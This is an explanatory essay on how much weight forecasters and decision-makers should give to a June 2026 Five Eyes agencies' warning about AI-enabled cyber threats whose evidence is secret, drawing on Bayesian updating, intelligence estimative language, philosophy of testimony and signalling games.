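# How much weight to give public warnings about AI from agencies that cannot show their evidence

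## What the agencies say about AI and what they keep secret

Classified-access agencies are government bodies that hold secret information they may not publish. Examples are the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend government networks, its British counterpart GCHQ, and the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. Several of these agencies also have the job of telling the public about dangers, so they issue warnings that a danger exists or is growing without giving the evidence. The NCSC has published assessments of artificial intelligence since at least 2024, and in 2026 the warnings became urgent. Forecasters have to decide how far a warning should change their view, and ministers and company boards have to decide whether to spend money because of it, but none of them can inspect the evidence.

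The best-known case dates from 22 June 2026, when the heads of six cyber security agencies published a joint statement on AI. The agencies all belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Stephanie Crowe signed for the Australian Cyber Security Centre, Rajiv Gupta for the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and Richard Horne for Britain's NCSC. David Imbordino, who directs cyber security at the NSA, signed for the United States, as did Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body that helps protect US infrastructure. Every signatory except Andersen works inside an agency that intercepts communications.

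The *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), as posted by the NSA, makes its central claim in two sentences. It says that frontier AI models (the most capable models at a given time) "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and to transform both cyber attack and cyber defence, and adds, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The rest is a few remarks on what attackers already do with AI and a much longer list of recommendations for company leaders. The statement advises boards to treat cyber risk as their own responsibility and make sure that their controls would work in a real incident. It advises companies to expose fewer systems to outside connections, install security updates faster, deal with old systems that no longer get updates, restrict who can log in to what, rehearse for breaches, and use AI in their own defence.

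The signatories concede that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". Reuters called the statement "light on details" in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026). The six signatories gave no figure, probability or source for what they wrote about AI in the statement's three pages.

### Which sentences could turn out false

By a rough count, about ten of the statement's nearly fifty sentences are claims about what AI can do or what attackers do with it. The rest are advice and calls to action.

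| Kind of sentence | Example | Could anyone find it true or false? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about AI capability | "The timeline is not years, it is months" | Only after settling what has to happen, and by when |
| Claim about attackers | "Adversaries are already using AI to move faster and more effectively" | Yes, from incident records, though outsiders see few of them |
| General advice | "Enforce strong authentication and regularly review permissions" | No. It is good advice with or without frontier AI |
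| Exhortation | "We must act now" | No |

The claims about attackers are the easiest to check and the least surprising. The NCSC had already written in January 2024, in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, that attackers of every type, states and criminals, skilled and unskilled, were using AI to some degree. The June signatories added that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. Researchers can measure something close to this, the time between the public disclosure of a flaw and the first attack that uses it. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, said that this time was already a matter of days. Discovery is harder to date because an attacker who finds a flaw usually tells nobody.

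Some of the other assertions would have been safe predictions in any of the last thirty years. The signatories wrote that "breaches will occur" and that new vulnerabilities "will emerge" as AI evolves.

The new part of the statement is its claim about capabilities, which is hard to interpret. The signatories did not specify whose expectations count as those of industry, and they named no survey, benchmark or forecast. "Months" does set a limit, which a strict reader could place at June 2027 and a generous one at June 2028. But the signatories did not explain how to recognise that AI has "fundamentally" transformed cyber capabilities, so a defender and a critic of the statement could both feel vindicated by the same events in 2027. Events in the months after June can be used to judge the claim only once someone has chosen a reading.

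The statement also uses the word "months" twice. The second use, near the end, makes a much weaker claim, that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". A company could act on that just by reviewing its risk register more than once a year. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the parent body of the Australian signatory, included only this weaker claim in its online summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026). The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber ops* followed The Guardian in reporting that models "capable of taking down governments and businesses" were only months away, but the quoted words are not in the statement. Forecasters who want to take account of the agencies' view should start from the statement itself, though most people will have seen the press version first.

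### What the agencies may know

An agency's warning deserves more weight than a well-informed newspaper column only if the agency knows something that the columnist does not. The June signatories did not tie any of their sentences to secret material, but readers infer from the letterhead that such material lies behind the warning. So the best an outsider can do is consider what kinds of secret material such an agency might hold and what each could establish about AI.

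The most relevant tests are of models that the public cannot yet use. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs such tests. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow for tests in classified environments. Evaluators therefore learn what a model can do before its release, and what it could do to help an attacker without its safeguards.

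Senator Mark Warner described one such test at a hearing on 11 June 2026. He said that Mythos, a model to which the US company Anthropic tightly limits access, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An unnamed official then gave a milder account to the Associated Press, in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026), saying that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which does not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

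Even when an agency knows a test result in full, the result covers only particular models on particular tasks, and nobody can work out from it alone when attackers will have something as good. Outsiders are also sometimes not far behind. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 cyber security experts and executives wrote to the US government that Anthropic's Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of the signatories regularly use other models, including open-source ones, for security audits.

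The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 its estimate had been eight months. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, though it cautioned that evaluations are an imperfect measure. AISI works with the NCSC, so some of the evidence behind the "months" in the June statement may already have been public.

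The six signatories do not seem to have had equal access to the models either. According to AIChief, Axios reported that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview while the NSA was using it. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, published by the trade site Security Affairs, reports that the order cut off the other four Five Eyes countries and stopped AISI in the middle of an evaluation. In *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), New Zealand's signatory said on 23 June that her centre was "accessing frontier AI models" and working with providers, but she did not name the models. Some signatories may have relied on what colleagues at the NSA told them.

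The agencies have intercepted communications, which outsiders cannot match. Intercepts could show that a foreign service is using AI to write malicious software, or how good an unpublished Chinese model is. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Australia told The Guardian, in remarks that the USSC reposted, that China or others could be developing models just as advanced as Mythos. She was conjecturing, but an agency with a good source might know. Still, an intercept is only evidence of what people believe and intend. Engineers boast to their superiors, and a foreign laboratory's own staff cannot be sure what their next model will be able to do.

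Incident reports come from victims who want an agency's help and would often prefer to stay out of the news. According to Computer Weekly, Horne disclosed that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting the UK's critical national infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. Such reports give an agency an early view of attackers' methods and targets. They are weaker evidence about AI, because network logs record what an intruder did but seldom whether a model helped, and Horne's figure covers incidents in general. Past incidents are also poor evidence about models that do not exist yet, which were the subject of the June forecast.

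The remaining source is what the companies tell officials. Anthropic briefed staff of CISA and CAISI on Mythos, according to Fortune (2026). Such a briefing can include internal results and release plans, and is probably an agency's best guide to what will happen in the next few months. But it comes from a firm with a product to sell. If an agency repeats the content in public without naming the source, people may mistake a company's view of its own model for an intelligence finding.

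None of this gives a cyber agency much insight into when AI will match human abilities in general. In their two-year assessment of January 2024, the NCSC's analysts simply assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" and added that the assumption needed to stay under review. They gave artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, as one example. Secret collection might reveal something about a foreign laboratory's progress, but the people best placed to judge the overall pace work at the AI companies, and many of them speak in public. An NSA director can draw on the agency's expertise to warn that attackers have a new tool, but not to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

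### Why the evidence stays secret

Agencies usually withhold evidence to protect sources and methods. If the NSA published a message between two foreign officers, they would learn that it reads their channel and switch to another. Even describing a source can do similar damage. In Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) tells US analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is, what access the source had, and what might have motivated or biased the source. These details help an official judge a report, but they would also help a foreign security service draw up a list of suspects.

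Agreements with allies further limit what agencies can publish. An agency normally needs a partner's consent to pass on a secret the partner shared, so a joint publication by five governments can include only what each contributor is willing to release. A partner that finds its material in a press notice will share less in future.

Publishing the evidence could also help attackers. If Mythos did find holes in classified networks, intruders could use a list of them until engineers had closed every one, and even knowing the type of flaw would help them.

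These are all good reasons for secrecy, but an agency with little evidence can cite them as easily as one with plenty, and political or budgetary motives may tempt it to hide how little it has. Agencies have established ways to release the substance of a report without revealing the source. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* include one on "tearline" production, which means writing a version of a secret report without its sensitive details so that more people may read it.

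Secrecy is a particularly poor excuse for leaving out a probability, because a phrase like "highly likely" doesn't reveal a source. In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC said it drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, and it still attached a probability word to most of its judgements.

### Probability and confidence

Analysts call such words estimative language. The terms come from a fixed list, and each is tied to a range of probabilities. The British list is the Probability Yardstick, which the UK government explains in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The American list is in Directive 203, which also allows a second set of words ("remote", "probable", "nearly certain" and so on) for the same ranges.

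| UK yardstick | Probability | US Directive 203 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
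| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The British list has gaps between its bands, which the American list does not, and its term "realistic possibility" means nearly even odds, though to an ordinary reader it sounds like a remote danger. In May 2025 the NCSC saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve, and it judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" before then. Using the table, a forecaster can convert these terms to 40 to 50% and 25 to 35%, and can later check the agency's forecasts against what happened.

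Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes how solid the basis of an estimate is, and so how easily new information could change it. Someone about to toss a fair coin puts heads at 50% with high confidence, because studying the coin further would not change the figure. The same person might also give a team a 50% chance of winning a football match between two unfamiliar sides, but with low confidence, since checking the league table could change the estimate to 80%. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Under Directive 203, American analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse them. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence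 staff, found that the directive did not define confidence levels, and that agencies use the term inconsistently as a result.

The June signatories used neither scale. "Are anticipated to", "is", "can become" and "will face" don't appear on either one, and the text gives no confidence rating. Written to the analysts' standards, the central claim might have read something like this invented version: "It is highly likely that by June 2027 criminals without specialist skills will be using publicly available models to find and exploit unknown flaws. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because it rests on tests of a few models." That forecast could be wrong, but readers could check it in June 2027.

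No rule obliged the signatories to write this way. Directive 203 covers the US intelligence community's analytic products, which must not be shaped for advocacy, whereas the June statement is openly a call to action. CISA is not a member of that community. In Britain, the yardstick binds the NCSC's assessment team, and the common standards of the PHIA, the office that oversees British intelligence analysis, are also meant for analytical products. Under those standards, analysts should separate judgements based on information from those based on assumptions alone. It would have been useful to know which kind the "months" judgement was. The difference between the two national scales may have made a joint wording awkward, though they nearly coincide at the upper end.

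The NCSC, one of the six signing agencies, gave both a probability word and a date in a separate forecast the same month. Computer Weekly reported its forecast that attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. The agencies may have no such estimate, secret or public, for their joint claim, because nobody had to make one. Readers who take "it is months" to mean a probability of 80% or 95% are supplying that figure themselves.

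## How far a warning should move a probability

A warning without a figure can still change a forecast, because the agency could have stayed silent. The more readily the agency would have published the same warning if there were no danger, the less the forecast should change. Forecasters can judge how likely that is and then calculate the change with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

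The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The forecaster's prior is the probability they gave the claim before hearing the warning, and it sets the starting odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the warning if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged.

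The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described trials in which analysts judged only the likelihood ratio while a computer kept track of the odds. Each analyst judged how likely a piece of evidence would be if war were imminent, and how likely it would be if war were not. If foreign troops moved to a border, and the analyst thought this twice as likely before a war as otherwise, the ratio was 2. This way, analysts did not have to defend their earlier opinions about whether war was coming. An outsider reading a public warning from the NSA can use the same method and estimate how often the agency would publish such a warning about a danger that turned out not to exist, which is easier than putting a number on how much they trust the NSA.

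### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that, within a year, criminals without specialist skills will use public AI models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Suppose also that a cautious agency warns 60% of the time when such a threat is real and 20% of the time when it is not. These numbers are illustrative, since no outsider knows the true rates for AI warnings.

Out of 100 threats like this one, 20 are real and 80 are not. The cautious agency warns about 12 of the real ones and 16 of the others, so 12 of its 28 warnings, or 43%, are right. The odds form gives the same answer. The agency warns about 60% of real threats and 20% of the others, a ratio of 3, so its warning raises the odds that a threat is real from 1:4 to 3:4.

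Suppose an eager agency warns about 90% of real threats and 60% of unreal ones. It catches 18 of the 20 real threats, more than the cautious agency does, but it also raises 48 false alarms. The ratio of the two rates is only 1.5, so its warning raises the forecaster's probability from 20% to 27%.

The absence of a warning should also change the forecast. The cautious agency says nothing in 72 of the 100 cases, and the threat is real in 8 of those, so its silence should lower the forecast from 20% to 11%. Silence from the eager agency should lower it to 6%. Someone who would raise a forecast on hearing a warning has to be willing to lower it when none comes, because otherwise the forecast can only go up.

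| Prior | Cautious agency warns | Cautious agency silent | Eager agency warns | Eager agency silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 3% | 7% | 1% |
| 20% | 43% | 11% | 27% | 6% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% | 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 92% | 67% | 86% | 50% |

Silence counts for this much only if the agency was watching the subject and would probably have spoken. If an agency publishes warnings about 5% of real threats and 1% of unreal ones, its warnings have a ratio of 5, but its silence lowers a 20% probability only to 19%. A cyber agency's silence about the arrival of human-level AI is similarly weak evidence, because the subject is largely outside its work. The forecaster also has to give the agency enough time to respond, since a week of silence after a new model appears means very little.

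The same calculation applies to a reassurance, and the ratio compares how often the agency would offer it when the danger is absent with how often it would when the danger is present.

The table also shows how much depends on the prior. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker, in *From Unreliable Sources*, blames some intelligence failures on analysts who believed trusted sources about implausible things, such as Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories, without asking how probable those things were beforehand. Tucker also describes the opposite mistake, in which Israeli intelligence held to its prior despite reports from human sources that Egypt planned to attack in 1973.

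### What the forecaster already knew

A prior should include everything public. If a warning then repeats some of those public facts, the forecaster must not count them again.

The June 2026 statement is a good test because it followed a similar claim from Anthropic. In April, Anthropic had said that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). New Zealand's NCSC introduced the June statement by referring to AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed and scale". The similar wording does not prove that the agencies relied on Anthropic, but a forecaster who read the April announcement had already heard much of the message.

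Suppose this forecaster began at 20% and gave the April announcement a ratio of 3, which raised the forecast to 43%. Using a ratio of 3 again for the June statement would raise it to 69%. That would be right only if the agencies had reached their view independently of the announcement and would have been just as likely to speak had Anthropic said nothing. More plausibly, ministers and company boards were asking about Mythos in June whether or not the danger was real, and the agencies had to publish something. Suppose that, given the April announcement, the agencies were 75% likely to issue the statement if the claim was true and 60% likely if it was false. The ratio is then 1.25, and the forecast rises from 43% to 48%.

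The probability still rises, because the agencies may have checked Anthropic's claims. If their own tests had shown that Anthropic was exaggerating, they would have been a little less likely to publish such an alarming text. The June statement therefore provides some confirmation, even to a forecaster who learned nothing new from its wording.

Zlotnick described the same effect in international crises. When a large power has spent weeks threatening a small neighbour, analysts already expect either an invasion or extreme pressure just short of one. Troop movements towards the border are then almost as likely without an invasion as with one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, although the movements look decisive in hindsight.

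How much the June statement added also depends on what the agencies meant. CyberScoop, a cyber security news site, took them to mean that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak would become broadly available within the year, despite the companies' efforts to restrict them. Many people who followed the field already thought that likely. The other reading, that coming models would surpass what industry expected, is more surprising and draws less on the April announcement. A forecaster who reads the statement that way can learn more from it but starts from a lower prior.

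### From a secret finding to a published warning

The public has different evidence from the officials who see a raw finding, because the finding passes through analysts, drafters, lawyers, press officers and, for a joint statement, partner governments before it becomes a public warning. Tucker treats reliability as the share of the original information that survives each step, and multiplies the shares. If a source passes on 90% of a message that reached it 50% intact, 45% of the original remains. Review before release sometimes catches errors, but it can also remove the caveats and the word that expresses probability, and the reader cannot tell what was removed.

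Suppose the cautious agency's analysts make an alarming finding 80% of the time when a threat is real and 10% of the time when it is not. An official who sees the finding can use a likelihood ratio of 8, which moves a prior of 20% to 67%. The agency publishes a warning after five in seven of these findings. It also publishes one in a seventh of the cases where its analysts have found nothing, perhaps because an ally asked it to sign or a minister wanted to look prepared. It therefore issues a warning 60% of the time when the threat is real and 20% of the time when it is not, as in the worked example. Members of the public who see only the warning should use a ratio of 3, which moves the same prior to 43%.

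The loss comes entirely from warnings with no finding behind them. If the agency never published those, a warning would carry the full ratio of 8 no matter how many findings the agency suppressed, as long as it suppressed true and false findings at the same rate. The suppression would then only make the absence of a warning weaker evidence.

Agencies do not publish a random sample of their findings. Reviewers may reject the cases with the weakest evidence, which makes the published warnings better supported than the average finding. They may also withhold the most specific cases to protect a source, which leaves the public with vaguer ones. If several teams estimate the same danger and the press office prefers the most striking estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high even when every team is honest. Outsiders never see the unpublished findings and estimates, so they cannot tell which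 kind of selection has the most effect.

A warning can also change the likelihood of what it warns about. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union several times that Washington would treat long-range missiles in Cuba as a very serious matter. Zlotnick pointed out that someone applying Bayes' rule mechanically would have taken these warnings as a sign that missiles were coming, although Kennedy meant them to make missiles less likely. He advised analysts in such cases to imagine that the odds were even before the statement and estimate directly what they would be after it. The June signatories also wanted to change behaviour. If companies take their advice, the probability of serious damage from AI-assisted attacks may fall, while the probability that attackers have the tools remains as high as the warning suggested. A forecaster needs to decide which of these probabilities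 to estimate.

### Witnesses who may be guessing

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of a witness whose reliability the hearer does not know. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set it out and compared it with a rival. In the model, a reliable witness always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random, as if by tossing a coin that may be weighted. Call the hearer's probability that the witness is reliable r, and the probability that an unreliable witness raises the alarm a. Then:

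probability of a warning if the claim is true = r + (1 − r)a

probability of a warning if the claim is false = (1 − r)a

likelihood ratio = 1 + r / ((1 − r)a)

With r at 0.4 and a at one third, these formulas give the cautious agency's 60% and 20%. The eager agency's rates correspond to r at 0.3 and a at six sevenths. So the eager agency knows the truth slightly less often than the cautious one, and raises the alarm much more often when it doesn't know.

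No agency issues warnings at random, but Merdes and colleagues defend the random witness as a way to represent a listener who doesn't know what drives a report when the truth does not. For an agency, the cause could be press interest, habit or a minister's wishes.

In the model, a report also changes the hearer's trust in the witness. When the cautious agency warns of something the hearer thought 20% likely, the hearer's probability that the agency is reliable falls from 40% to 29%. Trust rises only if the hearer's prior was higher than a. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect in people. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants who read short scenarios trusted sources less after unexpected claims, such as a clinical nurse specialist's recommendation of valium for a severe cough.

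This reaction can lead a forecaster to double count in a second way. Suppose they find a warning implausible, lower their trust in the agency to 29% because of it, and then combine that lower trust with the low prior to get 35%. The correct figure is still 43%, because the prior already accounts for the implausibility. The reduced trust applies to the agency's next warning, on another subject.

The model does not give a value for r, however. Merdes and colleagues simulated hearers who received ten reports from one source. Those who revised their trust after every report ended up about as accurate as those who kept it fixed. Merdes and colleagues concluded that neither approach can establish a source's reliability without relevant past cases whose outcomes are known. For agencies with classified access, those cases are earlier warnings whose evidence became public and forecasts that someone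 has scored.

### Giving no weight to evidence nobody can inspect

Outsiders cannot inspect the evidence behind the warning, but the warning itself is public, and it is evidence if the agency is more likely to warn about real threats than about imaginary ones. A strict sceptic, who thinks only evidence open to inspection should change a forecast, would leave this one at 20%. That requires a ratio of exactly 1, and so an r of zero, which means the agency is certainly guessing. A sceptic who cannot see the agency's evidence cannot be certain of that.

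Not knowing how reliable an agency is does not return the forecaster to 20% either. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, considered a hearer who knows only that a source does better than chance, and treated every pair of warning rates as equally probable provided that the rate for true claims was higher. Averaging the rates over those pairs gives a source that warns two thirds of the time when the claim is true and one third when it is false, a ratio of 2, which moves 20% to 33%. Bovens and Hartmann average the final probabilities instead, which gives 40%. A sceptic can fairly call the assumption generous. Someone who suspects that most agencies warn almost as readily about unreal threats as about real ones will end up closer to 20%, though still above it.

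Philosophical work on testimony, meaning what people learn from being told things, gives the sceptic little support. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers in the field, both reductionists and non-reductionists, accept it as an important source of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is reason to doubt it. Reductionists also require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and these reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony. Even on this stricter view, a hearer with good evidence that the speaker is reliable does not need to see the speaker's own evidence.

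Reductionism does give the sceptic a better argument. Its "local" version requires reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular subject, and the agencies have only a short public record on AI. That may well be a reason not to believe the June statement outright, but a forecaster does not have to choose between belief and disbelief. A move from 20% to 27% can reflect limited reasons for trust.

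The sceptic might also argue that giving weight to unexplained warnings encourages agencies to explain less. If so, parliaments and journalists have a reason to press for publication, but that doesn't change how likely criminals are to have the tools next year.

### Deferring to those who have seen the evidence

The opposite position is that the public should adopt the view of people who have seen the secret evidence, because those people know more. Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses a weather forecaster to explain complete deference. If she gives rain a 60% probability, so does Elga. He defers both to her information, because she has everything he has and more, and to her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information.

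Both kinds of deference are doubtful here. An agency has intercepts and test results that outsiders lack, but outsiders may know things the agency does not, especially if they work at an AI company. When the US order of June 2026 cut four of the Five Eyes countries off from Anthropic's newest models, some signatories may have known less about those models than the company's own engineers. Elga's rule for such cases is that someone who has secretly seeded the clouds should adopt the probability of rain that the forecaster would give if she knew about it. But an engineer cannot easily guess how an agency's analysts would respond to facts they have never seen.

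Elga would stop deferring to a drunk forecaster, however good her data, because he would doubt her judgement. He adds that complete deference is rarely reasonable even towards a sober one. If she were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. In the witness model, complete deference means setting r at 1, which makes the ratio infinite, so a single warning raises any nonzero prior to certainty.

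A forecaster also needs a probability to defer to. The June signatories didn't give one, and we can't infer it from the fact that they spoke. If the recommended precautions take little money or effort and are worth taking anyway, an agency could sensibly call for them when its own analysts put the danger at 30%. A reader who moved to 90% out of deference would then be three times as confident as those analysts.

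Philosophers disagree about whether an authority's word should replace your own reasons or be added to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Linda Zagzebski's view that it should replace them, while her critics say it is a very strong reason to weigh with the rest. *Preemptive Authority*, a paper on this dispute, raises the case of experts who predict a rain of millstones, where most people think it rational not to follow them.

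Replacement has the advantage of preventing double counting. When the NCSC's analysts attach a probability to a judgement, as they did in May 2025, they have already considered both the public and the secret evidence. Someone who takes their figure and then raises it because of a company's announcement may be using the announcement twice. Forecasters should therefore move their own figure towards a probability published by an informed agency. A likelihood ratio is better for a warning without a figure.

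Officials have another reason not to defer completely. Tony Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, argues that only a weak form of deference suits courts, or any other setting where people can publicly justify relying on experts. Ministers who spend money because of a warning must defend the decision to people who haven't seen the evidence either, so they need a reason to rely on the agency beyond its access to secrets.

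The obvious reason to give an agency's warning more weight is its past performance. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) simulated communities whose members gave more weight to peers who outperformed them. In simulations using a large set of real human probability judgements, members learned whom to defer to without being told who the experts were, and learned faster when they shared reputations. This kind of learning depends on seeing who turned out to be right, which the public cannot do when an agency's warnings specify neither an event nor a date.

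## What a joint signature adds

Six agencies signed the June 2026 statement, and most readers would give six signatures more weight than one. How much more weight they should give depends on what an agency would lose by signing a false statement and on how much the six relied on the same evidence.

### Messages that cost nothing

A message is cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still inform people. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows more than the receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. In their model the sender never reports the exact truth, only a range that contains it. The width of the range depends on how much their interests differ.

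Suppose a cyber agency knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 100, and every value is equally likely. A company wants to prepare to exactly that level. The agency wants the company to prepare to a level 10 points higher, because a breach also hurts the company's customers and the agency doesn't pay for the precautions. If companies believed exact figures, the agency would report 60 whenever the danger was 50. Companies would soon subtract 10, the agency would add more, and the figures would become meaningless.

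The agency can still convey something with a coarser message. Suppose it says only "low" or "high", and companies prepare to level 15 after "low" and 65 after "high". When the danger is 30, the agency wants preparation of 40, 10 points more than the companies do. That is 25 points from either response, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Below 30 it prefers to say "low", and above 30 "high". The companies' responses also make sense, since 15 and 65 are the midpoints of the two ranges. With a gap of 10 points between what the two sides want, a third word would not work, and with a gap of 25 or more, companies could learn nothing from any word.

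In this example, "high" covers everything from 30 upwards, so someone who hears it learns little more than that the danger is not small. A forecaster can read the June signatories' "months" in much the same way, because the agencies want companies to spend more on security than many would choose to.

An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on cheap talk describes two simple cases. If the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, the sender can reveal everything, and if their interests are directly opposed, the receiver should ignore the message. Agencies and the public fall between these cases because they share some interests. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports laboratory experiments in which senders revealed less as their interests moved away from the receivers', but consistently more than Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. People therefore seem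 to be franker than the theory implies, so even a warning that required no sacrifice from the agencies deserves some weight.

### Signals that cost more when they are false

A cost makes a message more believable only if it is higher when the message is false. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows why with an employer who can't tell good workers, who produce 2 units of value, from poor workers, who produce 1. Education costs a good worker half as much as a poor one, partly because Spence counts mental effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else, and that this education costs a good worker 0.75 and a poor worker 1.5. The extra pay of 1 is enough to make the education worthwhile for good workers but not for poor ones. The employer can then tell them apart, even if the education taught them nothing useful.

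If education cost everyone the same amount, whether 0.75 or 0.99, they would all get it and the employer would learn nothing. Similarly, a long drafting process doesn't make a public warning more believable, because a false warning takes about as long to draft as a true one.

Spence wrote about job applicants because they are not in the market often enough to build a reputation for honest signals. He noted that for more prominent signallers, a reputation can make signals credible, as the cost of education does for applicants. An intelligence agency issues warnings for decades, so it has a reputation to lose, but a wrong warning damages that reputation only if people find out it was wrong.

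Governments face the same problem when they threaten each other. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning, or they can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. An agency issuing a warning could tie its hands by naming an event and a date, or sink costs by spending its own money on protection against the danger.

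An agency that believes its own warning expects its spending on precautions to be useful, while one that doesn't expects to waste the money. The spending therefore seems to fit the rule about false messages, even though the money is gone whether or not the danger is real. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's two: costs that a sender pays in instalments and costs that it can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made senders more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs made them more credible when the costs were low. Spending on precautions that pay for themselves if the danger arrives looks like a reducible cost, so an agency might not have to spend much to be believed.

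### What readers can infer from missing evidence

If an agency published its evidence, readers could check the claim, and the agency would not need to back it by taking a risk. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range between cheap talk, where the sender can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, where the sender can keep quiet but cannot lie. Agencies that warn without showing their evidence fall in between, because they can mislead people but at some risk to themselves.

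When a sender could show proof and doesn't, the receiver has good reason to be suspicious. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a paper from the same year, developed this argument. Suppose ten people are selling used cars, and each has an inspection report with a different score from 1 to 10. Buyers who see no report assume the average, 5.5, so the owners of cars that score 6 or more show their reports. The remaining cars average 3, so the owners of the 4 and the 5 show theirs, followed by the owner of the 3 and then the owner of the 2. Only the owner of the worst car gains nothing by showing a report, so buyers can infer that a car without one scored 1.

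This reasoning works only if buyers know that every owner has a report and if owners can show it at no cost. Unless similar conditions hold for an agency, we can't conclude that it has the weakest evidence possible because it keeps that evidence back. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. In one of his explanations, investors can't be sure that a manager has a forecast at all, so a manager with a bad one can pass for a manager with none.

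Secrecy law further weakens the inference that an agency's unpublished evidence is weak. Suppose a reader thinks the evidence is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that an agency free to publish would do so 90% of the time if the evidence was strong and 10% of the time if it was weak. If the agency then published nothing, the probability of strong evidence would fall from 50% to 10%. If the law blocked publication in 80% of cases, however strong the evidence, the probability would fall only to 46%. If the law blocked every publication, it would stay at 50%, so an agency can't use the law as proof that its evidence is strong.

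Secrecy law doesn't explain why the June signatories gave no probability or date, so readers can still hold those omissions against them. Dye's explanation makes the omissions less damning, since the agencies may have had no agreed probability to hide.

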